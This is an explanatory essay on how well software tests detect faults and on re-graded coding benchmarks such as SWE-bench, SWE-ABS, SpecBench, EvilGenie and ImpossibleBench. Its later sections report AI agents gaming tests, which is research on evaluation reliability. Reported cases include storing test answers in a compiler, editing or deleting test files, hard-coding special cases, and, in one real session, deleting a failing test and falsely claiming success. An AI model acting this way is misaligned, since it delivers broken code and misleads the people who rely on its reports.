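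Developers often judge how thorough their tests are by measuring coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests run. Statement coverage counts the lines or statements run. Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision, such as both sides of an "if". Path coverage counts complete routes from the start of the program to its end, and a loop can create too many routes to test.

The faulty median function passed on two ordered lists, 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6, 8. These tests score 100% on all three measures because one list has an odd length and the other an even length, so together they run every line, both branches and both possible paths. The function is wrong because a line is missing, and coverage counts only the lines that exist. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) shows that even for very restricted kinds of programs, running every statement, branch and path is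 not nearly enough to guarantee that a program has no errors.

Coverage also doesn't depend on whether the tests check the results, as Zhu and colleagues note about such measures in general. A test that calls the median function and ignores the answer adds as much coverage as one that compares it with the right value. An agent told to reach 90% coverage could do so with tests that fail only if the program crashes. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage because it identifies code the tests provide no evidence about.

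Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them gives a different result on it than on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants they kill, leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. Changing `n % 2 == 1` to `n % 2 >= 1` in the median function creates an equivalent mutant, because the remainder is always 0 or 1. People often have to identify these by hand, since no general procedure can recognise them all.

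The two ordered lists kill most simple mutants of the faulty function. One that survives replaces `mid = n // 2` with `mid = n - 2`, which gives the same position for lists of three and four numbers. Its survival is useful because it shows that no test uses a longer list. A developer might then add the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which kills the mutant. But the new list is also in order, so the faulty function still passes.

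The score has this blind spot because the mutants are variations on the code the agent delivered. They show whether the tests detect small changes in that code, but not whether the code was right to begin with. A requirement the agent forgot has no code to mutate. If a mutation happened to correct a fault and changed the output on some test input, the tool would record that mutant as killed, like any other. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it was still unclear exactly how such measures relate to the correctness of a program that passes the tests.

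### Testing without a list of right answers

All of this assumes an oracle, and many programs don't have one available. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists or if using one would be too difficult in practice. People write many programs, such as a simulation of next week's weather, because they don't know the answer. Other programs produce so much output that nobody could check it all. Testers must then settle for partial evidence, which they commonly get in three ways.

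Property-based testing replaces the expected answer with a condition that every correct answer must meet. For the median, at least half of the numbers must be less than or equal to the result, and at least half must be greater than or equal to it. A tool generates random lists and checks the condition on each. When it finds a failure, it usually looks for a shorter list that also fails, so that a person can see what went wrong. The faulty function fails on 5, 1, 3 because it returns 1, and only one of the three numbers is less than or equal to 1.

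A property may accept wrong answers as well as right ones. This one allows only the median for a list of odd length, but for 2, 4, 6, 8 it allows anything from 4 to 6, so a function that returned 4 instead of 5 would pass. If thousands of random tests pass, the zero-failure bound applies only to how often the program violates this property on the kind of lists the tool generates, not to how often it fails in real use.

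Metamorphic testing runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the answers are related as they should be. If every road is two-way, the shortest route between two towns should be the same length in both directions, and a tester can check this without knowing the correct length. Shuffling a list shouldn't change its median, and adding 10 to every number should raise the median by 10. The function that never sorts passes the second test but fails the first.

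A program that passes many metamorphic tests may still consistently compute the wrong thing, so the choice of relations matters as much as the choice of inputs. A function that returns the ordinary average instead of the median passes both tests above on every list. Raising the largest number in a list of three or more shouldn't change the median, but it does change the average, so a test of that relation would catch the error.

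Comparing the agent's median function with Python's own is an example of differential testing. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. If no trusted library exists, the second program can be a competing product or a slow but simple implementation. Comparing a program with its older version reveals what has changed, but not the bugs that both versions contain.

Agreement between a program and a reference implementation is strong evidence only if the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Butler and Finelli discuss this issue for systems that run several versions of a program and use the majority result. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, independently of one another, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs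 and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Separate authors tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. There is even less reason to expect independent mistakes when one model writes both the program and the reference implementation from the same ambiguous specification.

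## Re-graded benchmarks: wrong code accepted and right code rejected

Every SWE-bench task has a reference implementation, the project's code with the human fix (the "reference patch") applied. Researchers can therefore take patches that passed the benchmark's tests, run them alongside the reference patch on new inputs, and look for differences. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) was an early example of such re-grading. It used EvalPlus to give HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, about 80 times as many tests, and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that the original tests had accepted.

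### The tests that SWE-bench leaves out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed in their fix, so a patch can break something that another file tests and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. Three tools had produced 877 patches that passed in SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers ran all of each project's test files on them. They counted a patch as wrong if at least one test failed with it but passed with the developers' fix. They reran such tests 20 times to exclude flaky ones, and disregarded tests of coding style, such as a check for trailing spaces.

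On average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong by this standard. The figure counts only patches that break something the project's developers had already written a test for, so the true share is probably higher. One of these patches changed how Django, a framework for building websites, encodes session data in an older format, and the new encoding didn't match Django's existing decoder. A test of the decoder revealed the mismatch, but SWE-bench doesn't run the file containing that test.

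Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no developer had tested for. It gives a language model the AI-written patch and the developer's patch, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. But two patches can behave differently and both be acceptable, so the researchers inspected 77 of these cases by hand. They judged 22 patches wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, because the issue didn't specify the behaviour where the patches differed.

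One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation turned off, creating a point raised an error about imaginary coordinates even though the point had none. The tool's patch removed the error by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. In an undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users tried to save certain figures. The tool's patch saved the figure without its canvas, the object that draws it, so the figure had no canvas after reloading. The reference patch kept the canvas available, but the issue required only that the crash stop.

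From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were certainly wrong. If all undecided cases were also wrong, the estimate would be about 31%.

### UTBoost and a misread log

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the reference patches and the patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers examined the tests and patches. They found inadequate tests in 36 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench.

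One of these tasks is to make a curve-fitting function in Seaborn, another plotting library, handle missing values in its inputs x and y. The project's own test covers only data with missing values in both. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only x had a missing value.

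For the tasks with inadequate tests, the new tests rejected 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified. These percentages are not comparable with the 7.8% above because they exclude the tasks in which UTBoost found no weakness.

The researchers also found a fault in how SWE-bench's harness reads the text log that records which tests passed. Some Django tests print a description on a second line, and the harness recorded descriptions such as "Tests altering of the primary key" as test names. More than half the tasks in each of the Lite and Verified subsets had errors in their recorded lists of tests. Correcting how the harness reads the log exposed 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified, some of which the new tests also caught. In all, the new tests and this correction changed 345 patches from pass to fail. The effect on the top scores was small. The leading agent on Verified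 fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with the runner-up.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens a test suite

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with UTBoost, found far more wrong patches. The researchers started with the 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 that had passed the original tests. They used GPT-5 to strengthen those tests in two stages.

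The first stage looks for code that the tests don't reach. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the project's tests, and writes more tests, including some for unusual cases. It then reviews its tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch. Next, an analysis program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of those lines, GPT-5 writes tests that run them.

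In the second stage, a language model writes the mutants, so they resemble mistakes a programmer might make more than a swapped plus sign does. The model is instructed to write a patch that concerns the same issue, passes the tests and is subtly wrong. A majority vote of three language-model judgments then decides whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong mutant passes the current tests, GPT-5 writes a test to reject it. If a mutant behaves the same as the reference patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

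One mutant was for Astropy, an astronomy library. To resolve the issue, Astropy must read a certain file format regardless of case, including the word "NO", which marks missing data. The reference patch converts each entry to upper case before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". It passes the project's tests because they contain only those two spellings, but it would fail on a file with "No".

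The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.78%. They rejected at least one patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it to fifth place, and the previous runner-up took the lead with 65.4%.

Most of the gain came from simply asking GPT-5 for more tests. These initial tests rejected at least one patch in 190 tasks. Targeting lines that no test had run raised the number of tasks only to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251.

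### A password that isn't text

The main example in *SWE-ABS* is another Django task. Django can start the command-line program for PostgreSQL, a database system, and has to give it the user's password. The issue asks Django to start the program with a Python function called `subprocess.run` and to pass the password in an environment variable, a named value that one program hands to another. The reference patch and a typical agent's patch differ in one expression:

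```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # reference patch
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # agent's patch
```

Environment variables must be text, and `str` converts the password to text if it isn't text already. The project's test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so both lines do the same thing and both patches pass. The strengthened tests also use a whole number as the password. The reference patch converts it to text, but the agent's patch leaves it as a number and fails. Twenty-five patches failed this way, including the one from the top-ranked agent. Measuring coverage would not have revealed the problem, because the original test already ran the faulty line.

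It is less clear whether all 25 patches are wrong. The fault would affect someone who typed a numeric password into Django's settings without quotation marks. But the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and the reason to expect a patch to support them is that the reference patch does. A developer might reasonably call these patches fragile and still merge them.

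Other rejected patches are plainly wrong. One Django issue concerns a "Save as new" button, which creates a copy of a record. The button should appear for users with permission to add records, but it appeared for those with permission to change them. An agent's patch required both permissions, so users who could add records but not change them still didn't see the button. No original test covered such a user. Two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic, as in this case, and 35 to incomplete fixes. The rest were mostly errors with data types, as with the password, or with boundary cases such as empty inputs.

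### Did the stricter tests reject valid patches?

GPT-5 writes its tests while looking at the reference patch, so a test may require behavior that is in the patch but not in the issue. The loosening steps are meant to prevent this, but when the researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand, 53 tasks still had tests tied to the reference patch. In one task, the issue was that the testing tool pytest crashed while displaying binary data. The reference patch fixed the crash and also limited the displayed value to 42 characters. The issue doesn't mention that limit, but a new test enforced it, so the test would have rejected a good fix with a higher limit.

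The researchers revised or removed these requirements before calculating the 19.78%. The 53 tasks with an over-strict test are 10.6% of all tasks. The researchers call this a false-negative rate, but it doesn't measure the share of rejected patches that were valid. Excluding every rejection in those tasks lowers the total by almost a quarter, from 2,184 to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches, so that share of the rejections depends on tests that people had to repair.

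The procedure also relies on language models to decide which mutants are wrong. Some check is needed because a mutant may not contain the intended fault. In one case the model described in detail a fault it had supposedly introduced into Matplotlib, but its code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. The model judge agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 mutants.

That result applies to the mutants, not to the agents' patches. If the judges label a valid alternative as wrong, GPT-5 will write a test that rejects it. The reference patch will pass that test, so later automatic steps are unlikely to flag the mistake, and only the manual inspection can catch it. The researchers assigned all 100 of the agents' patches in their sample to a category of error. This is reassuring, but people who set out to classify errors may be less inclined to ask whether there was one.

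### Why the rates differ

The table compares the share of passing patches in SWE-bench Verified that each check found to be wrong. The UTBoost row comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues, who ran the older tests on their own set of patches.

| Check | Passing patches | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the project's own tests | 877 | 7.8% |
| The same, plus PatchDiff and inspection of a sample | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) |
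| UTBoost's tests | 11,041 | 1.0% |
| SWE-ABS, with no rejections counted in the 53 repaired tasks | 11,041 | 15.2% |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 11,041 | 19.8% |

The last three rows cover the same patches, so the difference between 1% and 20% can only come from the checks. UTBoost used an older model and didn't search for untested lines or plausible mistakes. A low rate may therefore mean only that the re-grading was weak.

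The studies also treat doubtful cases differently. Wang and colleagues didn't count a patch as wrong if the issue left the behaviour open, as it did in two-thirds of the cases they inspected. A test suite can only pass or fail a patch, and if a strengthened test based on the reference patch happens to cover such behaviour, it will tend to fail the patch. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 11% and 20%, though nobody has applied both methods to the same patches.

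The agents also differ, with scores between 53% and 62% in the 2025 study and between 70% and 79% for the 30 agents in *SWE-ABS*. Better agents may have fewer wrong patches among those that pass, but the difference is modest. In the same simple harness, Claude 4.5 Opus lost 22% of its passing patches and the much weaker GPT-4o lost 28%.

By a rough calculation, the original tests were much worse at catching mistakes by Claude 4.5 Opus than by GPT-4o, the weaker model. If every patch that failed the original tests was wrong and SWE-ABS made no mistakes, GPT-4o had wrong patches on 83.2% of tasks. The original tests accepted wrong patches on 6.4% of tasks, a false acceptance rate of about 8%. Claude 4.5 Opus had wrong patches on 42% of tasks, and the tests accepted wrong patches on 16.4%, a false acceptance rate of about 39%. The assumptions are crude, but only large errors in them could account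 for such a difference. As agents improve, a fixed test suite may catch a smaller share of their remaining mistakes.

### Scientific code that reported its own success

A check inside an agent's own loop can be much weaker than SWE-bench's tests. In *More with Less* (Shen, Xu and Zhang, 2026), agents translated 30 scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, three systems for programming parallel hardware. The harness accepted a translation if it compiled, exited with code zero and didn't print a marker such as "FAIL". Otherwise, the agents tried to repair it. The study ran three language models in this harness and in an older one, LASSI.

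A language model then reviewed 999 of the resulting programs and their outputs. About 700 of them had passed the check in the loop, and the reviewer judged 117 of these to be wrong, which is about 17% of the passing programs and 11.7% of all those reviewed. The share of passing programs judged wrong was about 14% for the new harness and 22% for LASSI, which had also produced fewer passing programs.

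The most common fault, with 31 cases, was a placeholder that didn't do the real computation. One such program filled its output with zeros. Another 28 programs produced wrong numbers, and 25 had lost the step that verified the result. The harness relied on each program to report its own failure, and one of those 25 translations still printed "PASS" although it no longer compared its answer with anything.

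These figures depend heavily on the reviewer, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the three models that wrote the translations. Shen and colleagues report no comparison with human judgments. They also told the reviewer to fail any program whose output was empty or impossible to verify, so some of the 117 may be correct programs that gave too little evidence. The reviewer's median confidence was 0.95, but it assigned those scores itself, so they don't establish that its verdicts are correct. Still, many of the listed faults, such as an image filter with the largest possible error in every colour channel, take little judgment to recognise.

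### Correct code that fails

All of these studies began with patches that had passed, so they could not find correct patches that had failed. OpenAI looked for those in two audits.

The first audit covered SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had helped create in 2024. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) re-examined 138 of those 500, all tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

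In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type information when it draws diagrams. The developer who originally made this change wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct patch that calls the function something else fails before any test of the diagrams can run.

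In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. For example, one SymPy fix resolved three issues, and its tests cover all three, but the benchmark gives the agent only one of them. Models often fixed that issue and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that its model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty. The 82 faulty tasks it found make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and that is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

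An agent can pass some of these faulty tests if its training data included the answer. In one Django task, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and added it. A model that solved the stated problem without this knowledge would fail, so the test partly measures what was in the training data.

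### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later withdrew that advice in an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit is undated, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June, so the audit appeared after mid-June 2026.

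An automatic filter first read the descriptions, tests and attempted solutions for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. Two groups then reviewed those 286. In one, several agents based on Codex investigated each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline labelled 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task, and they identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%. The faults were of four types:

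- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the description doesn't specify, like the function name in pylint.
- Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests don't fully check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. In an example that The Decoder gives, from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

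Low-coverage tests cause false acceptances, and the other faults mostly cause false rejections. The human reviewers' labels differed most from the pipeline's on low coverage. The reviewers labeled it the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the pipeline labeled it the main fault for only 4.1%.

Both figures look far too low beside the results in *SWE-ABS*. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and in 97 of them at least one patch that had previously passed then failed. The results aren't quite comparable, because *SWE-ABS* sampled only tasks that some agent had passed and counted a task even if only one patch failed. But missing tests are hard to notice by reading the existing ones. *UTBoost* likewise found inadequate tests in 26 of the tasks that engineers had approved for SWE-bench Verified. Overly strict tests are easier to spot because they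 leave evidence, such as a working patch that fails with an error about a missing function.

OpenAI has a stake in these results because it builds models that the benchmarks grade, but its main conclusion has other support. A participant in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, audited the full set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That range is lower than OpenAI's, but it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

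### One fix's tests as a grader for every other fix

SWE-bench's selection rule establishes only that a task's tests distinguish the old code from the reference patch. Nobody designed those tests to check a different patch, such as one written by an agent.

The developers who wrote the tests knew their own fixes well, which leads to both kinds of error. The pylint developer knew that `get_annotation` existed and naturally imported it in a test. The Django developer had already converted the password to text and had little reason to test a number. OpenAI adds that an issue and its fix often come out of long discussions between a project's maintainers and contributors. They may have settled some of what the tests require in those discussions and never written it into the issue.

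Adding tests reduces false acceptances but can increase false rejections. Suppose again that a check accepts 20% of wrong programs and rejects 5% of correct ones, and that 60% of an agent's attempts are correct. The agent's score is 57% from correct programs plus 8% from wrong ones, or 65%. Now suppose stricter tests accept only 5% of wrong programs but reject 15% of correct ones. The score becomes 51% plus 2%, or 53%. Someone who wants working code is better off, because the share of accepted programs that are correct rises from 88% to 96%. But the new score is a less accurate measure of the agent, since it is seven points below the true rate of 60% and the old one was five points above it. So the fall from 78.8% to 62.2% doesn't by itself prove that the lower score is closer to the truth.

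The two errors can also offset each other in a benchmark score. SWE-bench Verified accepts many wrong patches and rejects some correct ones, so its overall scores may be more accurate than its grading of individual patches. This offsetting doesn't help a developer decide whether to merge a particular patch.

Trying a test suite on several correct solutions and several wrong ones can reduce both errors at once. SWE-ABS does a little of this when it loosens tests that reject equivalent mutants. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for grading models, which would at least remove the dependence on one historical fix. Neither approach helps if the specification leaves the correct behavior undefined. Any test of whether Matplotlib's canvas should still be available after reloading will either reject a patch that satisfies the issue as written or accept one that users may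 not want. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tool should notice the ambiguity and ask the user before it writes the patch.

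## Held-out tests: what happens when agents work towards the tests they can see

Agents evaluated on SWE-bench never see the tests that grade their patches. In ordinary work, though, an agent usually has the tests, runs them after each edit and keeps changing the code until they pass. This breaks the statistical guarantees of testing and favours passing the tests over being correct.

Many wrong programs pass any given test suite, and a loop that searches for a passing program stops at the first one it finds, correct or not. This is harmless for a median function, because the correct program is only a few lines long. But for a C compiler with 46 visible tests, storing the 46 answers takes far less work than writing the compiler. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

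Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, can show how far the visible score has drifted from the program's real quality.

### How SpecBench works

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks, each of which requires an agent to write a whole program. They range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel, which take about 1,500 and 110,000 lines in the researchers' own versions. Other tasks include a spreadsheet engine, a Game Boy emulator and a C compiler. The agent receives a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. An average of 93 held-out tests then grade the result. The researchers' version of each program passes both suites, so every task can be done.

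Each visible test exercises one feature. For a database, separate tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The agent's specification states that users will combine features, so in principle the held-out tests add no new requirements. Zhao and colleagues define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of its held-out tests, a gap of 65 percentage points.

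The study covers about 2,000 runs of the agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that the researchers paired with several models. An outer loop repeatedly asked the agent to improve its program and chose which version to continue from. One kind of loop always continued from the latest version, another from the version with the best visible score, and a third branched out from the most promising versions.

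### What SpecBench found

Agents scored nearly full marks on the visible tests in most settings, but much lower on the held-out tests. The average gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points, whichever loop the researchers used.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the researchers' version. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000, where a program passed every visible test and no held-out ones. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it poorly predicts the gap for any one project. Some small programs are difficult because of how their features interact, while some large ones divide into independent parts. Small test suites also add noise.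 The SQL database task, for example, has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.

Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and held-out scores, though even the strongest had some. The researchers judged strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice general-knowledge exam that is a crude measure of programming ability. Strong and weak models scored almost the same on the visible tests, and nearly all the difference was in the held-out scores. A team that switched to a cheaper model and looked only at its own tests might not notice that the programs had become worse.

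Longer search didn't close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. In one run on the C compiler task, Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Another version in the same run contained a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The outer loop compared only visible scores, so it selected the version with the table and discarded the real compiler.

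Giving the agent more visible tests, including some that combined features, narrowed the gap on the SQL database from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed it on several other projects.

### Is every gap a case of test gaming?

Test gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means making the tests pass without doing what the specification asks. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as evidence of it. The compiler made of stored answers is a clear case, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. A much larger share of programs had features that worked alone but not together. In the database with the 65-point gap, for example, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate.

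A gap of this kind can arise even if the agent ignores the tests completely. Suppose each feature has a 98% chance of working, and each pair of features has a 5% chance of clashing. A visible test of one feature passes with probability 0.98. A held-out test that combines five features passes only if all five work and none of their ten pairs clash. If these faults are independent, the probability of that is 0.98⁵ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 54%. The gap is 44 points, about the size of Claude Code's. Larger programs have more features and many more pairs, so these faults, without any gaming, would also explain why the gap grows with size.

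The effect of model strength also fits this explanation, because making the parts of a database share information correctly is hard, and weaker models are probably worse at it.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their tests on a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, before SpecBench and independently of it. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap of 14.5 points can't come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests, because they weren't used in the compiler's development. Nearly all of it came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error. The suite that guided its development, a collection of over 900 C programs, checks only that valid programs work. Of SpecBench's 299 held-out compiler tests, 150 come from that collection, so they weren't really held out for this compiler. If it passes all 150, as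 it should, its score on the other 149 is only about 66%.

The gap can also be small because a program fails both suites. Some of the compilers that agents produced for SpecBench didn't work at all, so their gap was zero. The held-out score is therefore the better guide to whether a program is usable, and the gap mainly shows how misleading the visible score was.

Whether a broken database results from gaming or honest failure matters to whoever wants to fix the problem, but not to the user. Hiding the tests or changing the instructions may discourage gaming, but neither will help an agent that can't design a coherent database.

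### What would tell gaming from honest failure

One useful control would be a second set of held-out tests that exercise single features, as the visible ones do. A program that passes the visible tests but fails these has been fitted to particular examples. If it passes both and fails only the tests that combine features, the more likely problem is that its parts don't work together. Another control would be to have some agents write the program from the specification alone. If their programs showed the same gap between visible and held-out scores, the gap would come from the held-out tests being harder rather than from agents seeing the visible tests.

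Zhao and colleagues report neither control, and their results don't show how much of the average gap comes from gaming. An earlier study in their paper has a similar weakness. Agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up 43 routines for graphics processors. The public score was the speed of the routine alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Between step 10 and step 100, the gap between the share of tasks that improved publicly and the share that improved privately grew from 26.4 to 57.8 percentage points. Some of the agents' changes were exploits, but a good change could be counted as one too. Doubling the speed of a routine that takes 1% of the training time shortens training by only half a percent, which is easy to lose in measurement noise.

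Reading the code gives more direct evidence, since a compiler has no legitimate reason to contain a table of test answers. A researcher can also design the task so that gaming leaves an unmistakable trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks and automatically detects when an agent takes one. No person or language model has to judge each case, but the method can't detect a shortcut that nobody planted.

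### EvilGenie: gaming on problems that agents can solve

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026; first released in November 2025) used 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest exercises. The agent worked in a folder with the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could edit all of these files. The researchers held back a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten per problem. These held-out tests are of the same kind as the visible ones, the control that SpecBench lacks.

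The study looked for gaming with the held-out tests, a detector for changes to the test files, and language models that judged the code. People then reviewed the flagged cases. The table gives the results for the 145 problems with sound tests.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
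| Stored test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial method or guess | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Clear cases of gaming the tests were rare, at one to three problems per agent. In Gemini's one case, it changed a test script, but its program was correct anyway. Gemini also deleted test files, but only after its programs had passed, apparently to tidy up.

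The fifth row is harder to interpret because it includes programs that solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, since a partial solution may be the best an agent can do in the ten minutes allowed. Including these programs raises Claude Code's rate from 2% to 23%.

The other nine problems had faulty tests, which contradicted the problem description or accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex stored test answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the increase is large. The tests for some of these problems were almost impossible to pass honestly.

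Held-out tests were an imperfect way to detect gaming. On the 145 sound problems, only nine programs from the three agents combined passed every visible test and then failed a held-out one. Four of the nine were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, three were partial methods, and two were clear gaming. Three other partial methods by Claude Code passed both the visible and held-out tests. Two of Claude Code's programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests, so checking only programs that pass those tests would miss them.

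When the held-out tests were of the same kind as the visible ones, few programs that passed one set failed the other. We would expect this if most of SpecBench's gap came from combining features, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the tasks were much shorter than SpecBench's and the agents were older.

### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed the ambiguity by changing existing tests so that they contradicted the specification, which made it impossible to pass them honestly. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, a changed test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent that passes must have violated the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents game the tests.

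The researchers made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts another, so that no consistent program can pass both. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench. The agents could see and edit the tests, but the researchers told them not to change them, and to stop and explain if a test disagreed with the specification.

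GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 49%. Some agents edited the tests, and others added special handling for the case being tested. The rates were much lower on the short LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

More capable models generally had higher rates, although newer Claude models did better than an older one. In SpecBench, by contrast, more capable models had smaller gaps. The two studies tested different models, but the opposite trends are another sign that the studies measure different things.

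GPT-5's 76% rate applies only to tasks with an incorrect test, which are far rarer in real projects, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 games three-quarters of its ordinary work. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the violations, the agent fixed the incorrect test. That broke an explicit instruction, but some developers would welcome it, provided the agent told them.

The rates also depended heavily on the agent's instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% in one condition and 1% when it was told to stop at flawed tests and not to change the code to fit them. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where looser instructions raised the rate from 54% to 66%. A harness that accepts only a pass gives an agent with a faulty test no honest way to finish, and letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better on SWE-bench than changing the instructions.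 With that option, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less.

Gaming also occurs outside benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%. In one, the agent couldn't convert a failing test to a new format, so it deleted the test and reported that the tests had been converted. Not all of these cases involve tests, but the 2% figure is closer to EvilGenie's rates on sound problems than to ImpossibleBench's.

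### Rates for the models of late 2026

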